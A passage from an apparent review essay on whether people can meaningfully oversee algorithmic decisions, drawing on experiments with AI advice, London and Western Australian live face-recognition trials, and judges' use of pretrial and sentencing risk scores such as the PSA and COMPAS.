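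This is evidence against the simplest version of the capacity explanation, but deferring took longer in this experiment than it does in most oversight. Participants had to open the chatbot, ask the question and read the reply, so the countdown left less time for deferring as well as for thinking. A supervisor at work usually has the machine's output in front of her already and can accept it with one click. Shaw and Nave also scored every timeout as a wrong answer. If people who ran out of time also counted as not following the chatbot, deference could have risen among the rest without showing in the table.

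An older experiment that varied workload instead of time gave a different result. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation while they also steered and managed fuel. After about 20 minutes, people were missing many of the automation's failures if its reliability stayed constant. People whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently. This fits the capacity problem, because the extra tasks took attention away from monitoring. But people with the same three tasks did much better when the automation's reliability kept changing. They had a reason to watch more closely and the capacity to do it, so workload was not the whole cause of the missed failures.

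*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are also more likely to defer when an output is harder to corroborate. This fits the idea that people defer because checking is demanding, but a harder check usually needs both more time and more knowledge, so the finding does not separate the effects of time and knowledge.

Motivation has a clearer effect. In the third study by Shaw and Nave, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. It also followed the chatbot's right answers slightly more often, so its members had become more discerning, not just more suspicious. Neither group had a time limit. Because the study combined payment with feedback, it cannot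 show which of them caused the improvement. Feedback may be harder than payment to reproduce at work, where it seldom comes so quickly.

Even the rewarded group followed most of the wrong answers, probably partly because they lacked knowledge, since the same people got 36% of puzzles wrong without the chatbot. In the first two studies, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it, while a high score on a short intelligence test protected people only in the first. On these puzzles, then, willingness to think explains more of the deference than limited processing power does. The result may not apply to a 300-page file, which nobody can check in a few seconds.

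### When the machine gives its reasons

A written explanation might make an AI's recommendation easier to check, because the reviewer can look for a flaw in the reasoning instead of starting from nothing. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in a field experiment led from Harvard Business School, reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 real applications to a social innovation competition run by MIT Solve, making 3,002 decisions in all. One group worked without AI, another saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

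Evaluators with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations than evaluators without it, and the effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. Agreement rose further when the AI gave rationales. An earlier account of the project, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), found that rationales swayed subjective judgements at every level of expertise.

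In the 2025 version of the paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than the people who worked alone. Adding a rationale made evaluators agree with the AI more often but did not improve their decisions further, and it may have led them to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential.

*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a later version that is less favourable to explanations. That version concludes that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. Evaluators who read a rationale wrongly rejected more proposals and made fewer overrides that corrected the AI. The researchers interpret this as people reading the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal themselves. If so, the rationale reduced the evaluator's work by replacing the check, not by making it easier.

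"Wrong" here means at odds with the judgement of four human experts, which was the benchmark. As Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* notes, nobody yet knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded. The paper plausibly attributes the result to the high mental load of rapid screening, but all three groups screened under similar conditions, so the experiment cannot show that a lighter load would have made the rationales less persuasive.

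### People who overrule the machine

Evidence from a real public office is mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. Since 2016, a statistical tool has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the child. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, spent time with the screeners for her book *Automating Inequality* (2018). She reported that they shifted their own estimates towards the score, and she worried that the tool was training the screeners, who were meant to question it.

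*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, is more reassuring. For a time, a software fault had fed the tool wrong inputs, so some of the scores shown to screeners were miscalculated. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with what screeners had done. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

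The two accounts are compatible. A screener may move her estimate towards a score that looks reasonable and still reject one that conflicts with what she knows about the family. The screeners had heard the caller's allegation, which the score did not reflect, and could look up the family's records. A person with independent evidence can notice that something is wrong without reconstructing the machine's calculation. The study shows that the screeners followed wrong scores less often than right ones, but not that they caught most of the errors.

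Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) questioned whether officials give special weight to advice from machines. In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants made a decision with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. The second experiment did find "selective adherence", meaning that people followed advice more when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person it concerned, whether the advice came from a machine or a human. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal over Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefits, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert.

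These experiments test whether people trust an algorithm more than an expert, not whether they catch mistakes. Someone who uncritically accepts advice from both, as a satisficer might, would show no automation bias. Selective adherence also makes people less likely to challenge errors that fit a stereotype, so human review may give the least protection to those who already face prejudice.

People also reject advice they should take. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose whether to rely on a statistical model or a human forecaster. Those who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, lists both this aversion and over-reliance as risks.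 *AI Consilium* cites a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 alone did well on the same cases.

Physicians made both errors in the dermatology experiment. In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the system was right, and in 61 of these the physician failed to adopt the correct answer. In 17 other decisions, the physician started with the correct answer but abandoned it when the system was wrong. By this count, physicians lost more right answers by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. But the comparison depends on how often the system is right, and the 17 errors are more serious for a supervisor, because her employer relies on her to catch the machine's mistakes.

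### From the laboratory to the workplace

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, concluded that the great majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight that governments ask of them. In the more recent trials, physicians with minutes to spend on each case followed wrong advice, which partly supports his conclusion, but the trials are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in a hospital.

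The experiments may underestimate how many errors people miss at work, partly because they included so many errors. The Pakistani doctors in the flawed-advice group received wrong recommendations in half their cases, and the radiologists in 30% of the cases that followed the first ten. Few employers would keep a tool with such a high error rate. A worker who has seen hundreds of correct outputs in a row has more reason to relax than a volunteer in a one-hour session.

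Other differences favour the professional. A doctor can examine the patient, order a test or ask a colleague, whereas a participant has only the text on the page. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks, not real-time consultations. A professional may also know from experience where a particular tool goes wrong, and she has more to lose from a mistake than a participant paid 20 cents per puzzle. But she may have many patients waiting, which leaves less time to use these advantages.

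Experimenters can randomly assign people to receive right or wrong advice, which lets them show that the advice changed people's answers. This is rarely possible in a live service, because nobody would deliberately give a child-welfare screener a false score to see whether she noticed. De-Arteaga and her colleagues could study how screeners handled errors in real cases only because the software had already failed.

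## Police officers judging live face-recognition alerts

Police officers who use live face recognition usually find out within minutes whether an alert was right, because they can ask the person the software flagged to show identification. Researchers can therefore compare what the officers believed with the truth, without planting errors or waiting for the software to fail.

### From the camera to the stop

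Police set up cameras in a busy place and load a watchlist, a set of photographs of people they want to find. The software detects each passing face, turns it into a numerical template and compares it with every template on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score. If a score reaches the threshold the police have chosen, the system raises an alert and displays the two pictures. In London, an officer in a control room or van usually compares the pictures and either dismisses the alert or radios a description to colleagues on the street, who stop the person and ask for identification.

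The score measures how alike two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. With a lower threshold, the system finds more of the people on the list but also flags more strangers, so the threshold determines how many errors the officer has to catch.

No officer could repeat the system's search by hand. According to the Metropolitan Police's deployment log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), cameras in Ilford, London, scanned an estimated 18,285 faces in six hours on 6 January, using a watchlist of 16,843 people. Comparing every face with everyone on the watchlist takes about 308 million comparisons, or 14,000 a second. A person comparing one pair of faces per second without a break would need nearly ten years. The officer also cannot know whom the system missed.

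An officer can check an alert without repeating the search, since she only has to compare one pair of pictures. She also has few alerts to check, as the Ilford cameras produced just 12. But the person is walking away, so she may have only seconds to decide. Even with more time she might get it wrong, because the software has searched thousands of photographs for one that resembles the passer-by, and so even a wrong match may look right.

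### Forty-two alerts in London

The Metropolitan Police tested live face recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Two researchers at the University of Essex studied the last six deployments, from June 2018 to February 2019. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial*, drew on observation in the control rooms, police briefings and conversations with officers on the street. The threshold was 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, as the manufacturer recommended. The system raised 46 alerts, and 42 were suitable for analysis. Their records give this breakdown:

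| Location (two deployments each) | Alerts | Rejected by officers | Person lost in crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford | 23 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers judged 26 of the 42 alerts credible (62%), and identity checks confirmed 8 (19%). The claim that officers overestimated the system's accuracy about threefold is based on these figures. However, nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected or the 4 who disappeared into the crowd, so the system may have been right more than 8 times. Davies (2019) reported in *Over 80% of facial recognition suspects flagged by London's Met Police* that 81% of the people flagged were innocent, but this figure counts all 20 unchecked alerts as errors. A safer calculation uses only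 the 22 people whom officers stopped. Officers judged all 22 matches credible and 8 were right, so they still overestimated the system's accuracy by a factor of 2.75.

The officers were supposed to act on the balance of probability, meaning that a match had to be more likely right than wrong. Only 36% of the completed stops were of the right person, but the sample is small. If each match had an even chance of being right, a result this poor would still occur about one time in seven.

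The 16 rejections show that officers did not simply defer to the system. Some were easy because the system had matched a person with someone of a different gender or ethnicity. If all 16 were correct, officers caught about half of the system's errors before anyone was stopped. But in two of the eight correct matches, officers in the van had rejected the alert, or were about to, when a colleague stopped the person anyway. Both people would have been let go if the officers had deliberated longer.

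The software's scores separated correct matches from wrong ones better than the officers did. Fussey and Murray list scores for the 17 completed stops in Soho and Romford. None of the nine wrong matches scored above 0.60, while six of the eight correct ones did. A threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops and missed two of the eight correct matches. That threshold is chosen in hindsight from only 17 cases, but the police could have prevented many wrong stops by raising the threshold, without needing better judgment from the officers.

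### Seconds, and other reasons to stop someone

Some of the mistakes closely fit the capacity problem. In Stratford, the street team stood so near the cameras that a flagged person reached them within a few seconds. In Soho, the radio and tablets failed, so an officer left the van to chase a man on foot and stopped the wrong person. A later review, with more time, found important differences between the two pictures. In Romford, two alerts came a minute apart, and the control room was too busy with one to deal with the other. An officer with a handheld device stopped the second person, who was also the wrong person.

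Other mistakes had little to do with overload. During the second Stratford deployment, the system raised one alert in ten hours. Officers bored by the long wait rushed to respond to the alert, which was a false match. At briefings, officers heard that an alert was never enough by itself, but at one they also heard that the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. Such a claim encourages officers to trust the system too much, however few alerts they handle.

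Fussey and Murray also describe a "presumption to intervene". At the second Romford deployment, when officers in the van disagreed about a match, the policy was to stop the person. Street officers' handheld devices received the same alerts as the van, plus weaker matches below the threshold. These officers frequently overruled the control room when it decided against a stop, but never when it decided in favour of one. In one case, five plainclothes officers surrounded a 14-year-old boy in school uniform and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room later judged the match not credible, and an identity check confirmed he was the wrong person.

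An officer can follow this presumption even when she thinks a match is probably wrong. She may still order a stop because a wanted offender might otherwise get away and a short conversation will settle the question. Stopping someone is an easy way for the police to check a match, but the person stopped bears much of the harm if it is wrong.

Officers also became more sceptical. They accepted all five alerts in Stratford and first rejected one midway through the third deployment, but across Soho and Romford they rejected 16 of 37. They still had to decide quickly, so limited time cannot fully explain their early deference. Experience may have made them less trusting, but the locations, watchlists and equipment also changed, and officers in Stratford may have had the least time to decide.

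### Errors per face and errors per alert

The Metropolitan Police did not use its right to reply to a draft of the study. It attacked the findings after publication, according to Thompson (2019) in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. Fussey and Murray themselves describe the main statistical objection, which is that other evaluators of the technology want to divide the number of false alerts by the number of faces scanned. This gives a far lower error rate because the cameras scan thousands of faces an hour and rarely raise an alert.

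The Western Australia Police Force reported the final figures from its 2026 trial in *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. The three-month figures come from Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia*. For comparison, Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* describes six months of scanning by the British Transport Police, who police the railways.

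| | Western Australia, first three months | Western Australia, full trial | London railway stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 | over 500,000 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 | 1 |
| Wrong alerts | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Wrong, as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% | under 0.0002% |
| Wrong, as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% | 100% |

Both rates are correct. Someone who walks past the cameras in Perth has about a 1 in 153,000 chance of being flagged by mistake, while an alert has about a 1 in 32 chance of being wrong. An officer who judges an alert by the first figure will trust it far more than she should. The railway trial's only alert was wrong, even though the trial had a lower rate of false alerts per face scanned than the Australian one.

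The share of alerts that are wrong depends heavily on how many of the people walking past are on the list. The Western Australian system raised 283 correct alerts and 9 wrong ones. Suppose police used the same cameras and threshold on the same number of people, in places where people on the list were a hundred times rarer. They would expect about 3 correct alerts and about 9 wrong ones, so three quarters of the alerts would be wrong even though the error rate per face was the same. An officer who has learned on a busy high street that alerts are nearly always right can't assume the same at a railway station, where people on the list may be rarer.

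Civil Liberties Australia also objected to how the police calculated accuracy. Its executive director, Bill Rowlings, argued that the calculation should depend partly on how many of the 122 arrests lead to convictions, according to UA.News' *Western Australia Police scanned 1.38 million faces in trial*. But that would test more than the face match, since a court can acquit someone the system identified correctly.

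### When alerts are usually right

London's system now appears to be much more accurate than the one Fussey and Murray studied. It scanned more than 3 million faces from September 2024 to September 2025 and raised 10 false alerts, a police official told The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that deployments led to 962 arrests in the same period. If each arrest began with a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports a similar count for another period, with 12 false alerts in a year, again from more than 3 million faces.

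The threshold in the 2026 log is 0.64, up from 0.55, although scores from different versions of the software may not be comparable. In the first four deployments listed, the system raised 33 alerts. Police confirmed 32 as correct and recorded none as false. They made arrests after 15 of the alerts and took no action after 14, so a correct match often gives them no reason to act. Big Brother Watch (2025), which campaigns against the technology, objected that most of the people flagged in London were not the serious wanted criminals the police say they are looking for. When matches are nearly always right, deciding what to do about them may be harder than checking them.

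Deferring to such a system does less harm on average. In Western Australia, the system wrongly flagged nine people in five months. The police commissioner said that every false alert led to an interaction with the person, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026), so officers did no better than if they had followed every alert without looking at the pictures. Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that police in London did not stop four of the ten people whom the system had wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six. Across both places, officers caught 4 of 19 errors before a stop, compared with up to half in the earlier trials.

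The theory of rational inattention predicts such a decline, because an officer who expects the system to be right has little reason to look closely. But a higher threshold also removes errors that are easy to spot, such as matches with someone of the wrong gender, and leaves the lookalikes, so officers may be trying just as hard on harder cases. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by showing officers pairs of faces without saying which ones the system had matched.

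Officers also get little practice at spotting errors when a whole force sees about ten a year. Training could partly make up for this. But the UK's data protection regulator found that the Metropolitan Police was not refreshing its live face-recognition training or officially recording who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

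The identity check on the street is a much stronger safeguard than the glance at two pictures. A name, a document or a fingerprint gives the officer evidence that did not come from the machine, like the caller's allegation in Allegheny County. Both forces say that no false alert has led to an arrest, whereas searches of stored images, where the detective has no person to ask, have led to wrongful arrests. But the street check happens only after the police have stopped someone. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* describes the case of a community worker whom London officers detained in 2024 after a false match. The worker challenged the technology in the High Court and lost in April 2026.

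The people affected by false alerts may not be a random sample of passers-by. Eight of London's ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The police replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

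## Judges who receive a risk score

Judges in many American courts use a risk score, a statistical estimate of how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court, when they decide whether to keep someone in jail before trial. Some courts and parole boards also use scores for sentencing and early release. A judge who jails someone before trial never finds out whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released, whereas a police officer who stops the wrong person usually finds out within minutes. A score draws on more past cases than any judge could remember, and the judge may have almost no time to consider it. According to *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, from the American association of criminal defence lawyers (NACDL), judges often decide on release "in a matter of seconds".

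### From nine facts to a recommendation

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* that dozens of American jurisdictions give their judges the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. It uses nine facts: the person's age and eight details of the current charge and criminal record. It does not use race or gender. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a flag for the risk of violent crime.

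Suppose police arrest a 22-year-old man for shoplifting while he is awaiting trial on another charge. He has one earlier conviction for a minor offence, and he missed a court date last year. The PSA's published scoring rules give him these points:

| Fact | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 |
| One earlier conviction, for a minor offence | 1 | 1 |
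| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 |
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 |
| Total points | 4 | 7 |
| Score from 1 to 6 | 4 | 5 |

He has two of the four points needed for the violence flag. If he were a year older, his score for a new arrest would be 4.

Each jurisdiction then applies its own rules to turn the scores into a recommendation, such as release on a promise to return to court or cash bail, a sum the man must deposit before he can leave jail. These rules reflect local policy, so the same man might get a different recommendation in another county. The judge is free to ignore the recommendation.

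A judge with the criminal record in front of her could redo this calculation in a minute. But she cannot check whether the points are right, because the designers derived them from about 750,000 past cases. She also cannot check the prediction against the man, because even if the score is sound and 40% of people who share it are arrested again, he might not be. More time would not help her with either check, but she could use it to find out what the score leaves out, such as why he missed court.

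That information could be valuable, because the scores are only moderately accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, cites a survey of six pretrial tools, including the PSA. The tools would rank a person who went on to reoffend or miss court as riskier than a person who did not between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

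### Why following the score may be easier

In *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report for the French government, the mathematician Cédric Villani argued that judges would be tempted to defer to algorithms. When an algorithm presents a prisoner as dangerous, he wrote, it is "far easier" for a judge to accept that assessment than to study the record and decide to free him.

On this argument, judges defer to the score for two reasons. Reading the record takes time, which is the capacity problem. Freeing a prisoner is also risky for the judge, because the public may blame her if he commits a crime, whereas nobody can show that a prisoner she kept in jail would have been harmless. Fear of blame would lead judges to follow high scores more readily than low ones.

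A judge who is short of time and settles for a good-enough answer could take it from the risk score, a bail schedule or her own habits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton in which a rule using only two factors best predicted the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants. According to NACDL, nearly 70% of American counties rely to some extent on bail schedules, which set an amount for each offence.

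### Two trials with the score hidden and shown

Researchers at Harvard's Access to Justice Lab and their colleagues ran randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah to study how judges use the PSA. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge received the PSA. Nobody could influence which group a case went into, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). At a hearing, the judge chose mainly between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit.

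The Utah judges had much less information. They decided from a file, without a hearing or any input from the defendant or lawyers on either side. The file contained the charges and an officer's account of the arrest, usually a paragraph or two. Judges could also search online for a criminal record.

The researchers calculated the PSA's recommendation in every case, including those where the judge did not see it. The percentages below come from the counts for 1,891 Dane County cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) and from Imai and colleagues' figures for 9,855 Utah cases.

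| | Dane County, PSA hidden | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA hidden | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended release | 15% | 11% | 80% | 72% |
| Cash bail when the PSA did not recommend release | 43% | 52% | 85% | 84% |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |

The Dane County judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation three times out of four when she saw it (second column), but this rate doesn't measure how often she deferred to it, because her decisions matched almost as often when she had not seen it. Showing her the PSA raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, and in Utah the rise was about 6 points.

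The Utah judges imposed cash bail on 72% of the people the PSA recommended releasing, even though they lacked time and information. Those constraints are therefore not enough to make judges defer. But a high override rate does not prove that judges are checking the recommendations carefully, because a judge who imposes bail in most cases anyway can reject a recommendation of release as quickly as she could accept it.

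The trials also give mixed evidence on whether judges follow harsh recommendations more readily than lenient ones. In Dane County, a recommendation of cash bail made bail more likely by 8 percentage points, while a recommendation of release made it less likely by 3. Villani's argument predicts this pattern, but the sample is too small to show that the two effects differ. In Utah, harsh recommendations had no visible effect, perhaps because judges already imposed bail on most of these people. Recommendations of release made bail less likely by 8 points there, so some judges may have treated the PSA as a reason to release someone.

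### Did the decisions improve?

It is hard to measure whether the PSA led to better decisions, because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore compared the two groups. Chance decided who went into which group, so the number of people who would commit no crime if released should be about the same in both. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and that number is 750. If the judge releases 600 of the 750 without the PSA and 590 with it, she must have imposed bail unnecessarily on 10 more people when she had the PSA. The researchers can count the 600 and the 590, because these people were released and committed no crime, so they can calculate the difference without knowing the 750.

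Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not significantly change how often the Dane County judge was wrong. They also estimated that if the court had followed the PSA automatically, more people who posed no danger would have had to pay bail.

These results are provisional because they use interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) also points out that the 2020 analysis of the trial covers only one judge. Another judge might have followed the PSA much more or much less. The Utah trial took place in four counties, and the small rise in agreement there makes it less likely that the Wisconsin judge was unusual.

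Imai and colleagues raise a more basic objection to treating a score as a recommendation. A risk score estimates what will happen if the judge releases someone without bail, but the judge needs to know what difference bail would make. Bail may prevent a crime, fail to prevent one, or even cause one. Two people with the same score can therefore need different decisions, and a judge who departs from a high score is not necessarily making a mistake. In the Utah data, whether judges did better with the PSA depends on how much harm one thinks bail itself does, with greater harm favouring showing judges the PSA.

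### How Kentucky's judges went back to their habits

Both trials compare cases with and without the PSA, but neither shows how judges' use of a score changes over the years. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson, examines this. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score and to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. If judges had made no exceptions, about 90% of defendants would have been released without money bail. Judges released only 29% this way at the first decision.

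At first, judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and within a few years judges had largely returned to their old habits. Kentucky's judges already received risk predictions before the law changed its recommendations for using them, so the early change suggests that a recommendation can influence judges even when it contains no new information about the defendant. One possible reason is that following an official recommendation gives a judge some protection if the defendant later commits a crime.

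The effect faded in other places too. When a large Texas county introduced risk assessment, release without money bail rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but neither change lasted more than two months. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on a score that Virginia's judges use in sentencing. Its influence on decisions also declined over time. If judges were gradually coming to trust the score too much, its influence should have grown.

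Judges may also have stopped following the scores because they doubted them. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) argues that a score that misrepresents risk can make the officials who use it seem less legitimate. A judge who worries about her standing may then have as much reason to avoid relying on a score as to use it to shield herself from blame.

### Most overrides made decisions worse

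*Judging Risk* reports a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, rejected up to 66% of the pretrial service's recommendations to release people. Whether this independence is good depends on what the judges know that the recommendations leave out.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), which covers 62 American bail judges. The court assigned cases roughly at random, so the researchers could compare judges on similar groups of defendants. They estimated how much misconduct resulted when each judge overrode the algorithm, and how much there would have been if the algorithm had decided and released the same share of people. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and for most of them the overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10%, about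 six judges, did better than the algorithm.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges seem to have used the additional information in the file more skilfully. They were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this was a weak predictor of who would reoffend or miss court. All the judges could see these facts, but the weaker ones gave weight to the wrong details, and more time with the file might not have corrected this.

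These results differ from the Dane County estimate, in which following the PSA alone would have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. The places and tools were different, and the Dane County comparison treats every unnecessary use of cash bail as an error, which counts against a tool that recommends bail often. Together, the results show that whether judges should defer to a score depends on the tool, the judge and how bad one thinks each kind of mistake is.

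Judges' own shortcuts also lead to errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise work by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained a more advanced algorithm on past bail cases. Judges released people with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as people with a 48% risk. They were too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh on low-risk people facing serious ones. The current charge is the easiest thing to notice in a file, and a hurried judge may rely on it the way other supervisors rely on a machine's output.

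Overrides can also introduce bias. In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges tended to give black defendants longer sentences than their risk scores implied. People the algorithm recommends for leniency may therefore not benefit equally, even if the score itself is fair.

### The three per cent in Catalonia

Prison officials in Catalonia appear to behave very differently from the American judges. Since 2009, they have used an algorithm called RisCanvi to assess prisoners for risks such as violence or reoffending. The results inform decisions on temporary leave and parole. Staff can change the risk level the algorithm assigns, but they reportedly do so in only about 3% of cases.

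That figure alone cannot show how much judges defer, for the reasons given in the earlier examples of override rates. Agreement can be high because the tool usually makes the same recommendation. New York City's assessment recommended release without conditions in 88% of cases between 2021 and 2023, according to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City’s Pretrial Release Assessment*. A judge who released everyone without conditions, and without reading anything, would have agreed with it 88% of the time.

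Catalan staff have another reason to agree with the result, because they help produce it. They interview the prisoner and rate dozens of risk factors, such as drug use and family support, before the algorithm combines the ratings. If a psychologist thinks a prisoner is dangerous, some of her ratings will already reflect this. She could also adjust a rating to get the result she expects, and no override would appear in the records. An American judge typically receives a score that someone else has calculated from a criminal record, so she can disagree with it only in her decision.

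Deference may still explain much of the low rate. Someone who can rate each of forty factors may not know how to weigh them together, and may leave that to the algorithm. To test this, researchers could ask staff to write down their own estimate of the overall risk before they see RisCanvi's, as some of the experiments with doctors did.

### Parole cases before the lunch break

If judges defer because they lack the energy to think, they should defer more as the day goes on. A well-known study of Israeli parole hearings seems to support this, although it did not involve an algorithm. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who spent about six minutes on each case. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. The share returned to about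 65% after a food break.

The researchers suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then make the easiest choice and leave the prisoner where he is. Favourable rulings took about 7.4 minutes, compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones, so refusing may have been less work. A tired judge who receives a risk score might instead find it easiest to follow the score's recommendation.

However, the cases did not come before the judges in random order. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), found that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually went last. These prisoners won about 15% of their cases, compared with 35% for those with lawyers, so the success rate would have fallen towards the end of a session even if the judges never tired. Danziger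 and his colleagues replied that the decline remained after they took legal representation into account.

Andreas Glöckner offered another explanation in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (2016). Because favourable rulings take longer, a judge who sees that a break is near may avoid starting a case that looks long. The last cases before the break will then be mostly quick refusals. His simulations showed that such planning could produce a substantial part of the decline. If so, judges are still managing scarce time, but the time pressure affects which cases they hear before a break rather than how they decide them.

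The study is therefore weak evidence that fatigue changes decisions, and even weaker evidence about risk scores. A better test would put cases in random order, show the score in half of them, and measure whether judges follow it more closely late in a session.

### A risk score with a warning attached

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide how much a judge must understand about a risk score. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. A tool called COMPAS rated him as high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

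Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process. The company that sells COMPAS treats how the tool weighs its inputs as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, whereas the score described how people like him had behaved in the past. He further objected that the score took his gender into account.

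The court rejected the appeal. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information about himself that went into the score, even if he could not see how COMPAS combined it. The sentencing judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The court held that a judge may consider COMPAS as one factor among several, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The judge must have other reasons that independently support the sentence.

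The court also required written warnings in any report that gives a judge a COMPAS score. The warnings must say that the method is secret and that the score is based on data about groups. They must also say that some studies have raised concerns about how COMPAS treats minorities, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that it needs regular monitoring and updating.

The court's solution relies on the judge to make up for the weaknesses of a score she cannot examine. She knows from the warnings that the score may be wrong, but not whether it is wrong in this case or in which direction. She can trust every score a little less, but the warnings don't help her tell accurate scores from inaccurate ones. Green argues that rules like this falsely reassure governments by making a doubtful algorithm acceptable on the assumption that a person will correct it.

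In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021), Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings. They asked 878 Americans with jury experience to estimate the risk posed by each of 50 real defendants and decide whether to grant bail, given information about the defendant and a COMPAS prediction. The researchers knew which defendants had gone on to reoffend within two years.

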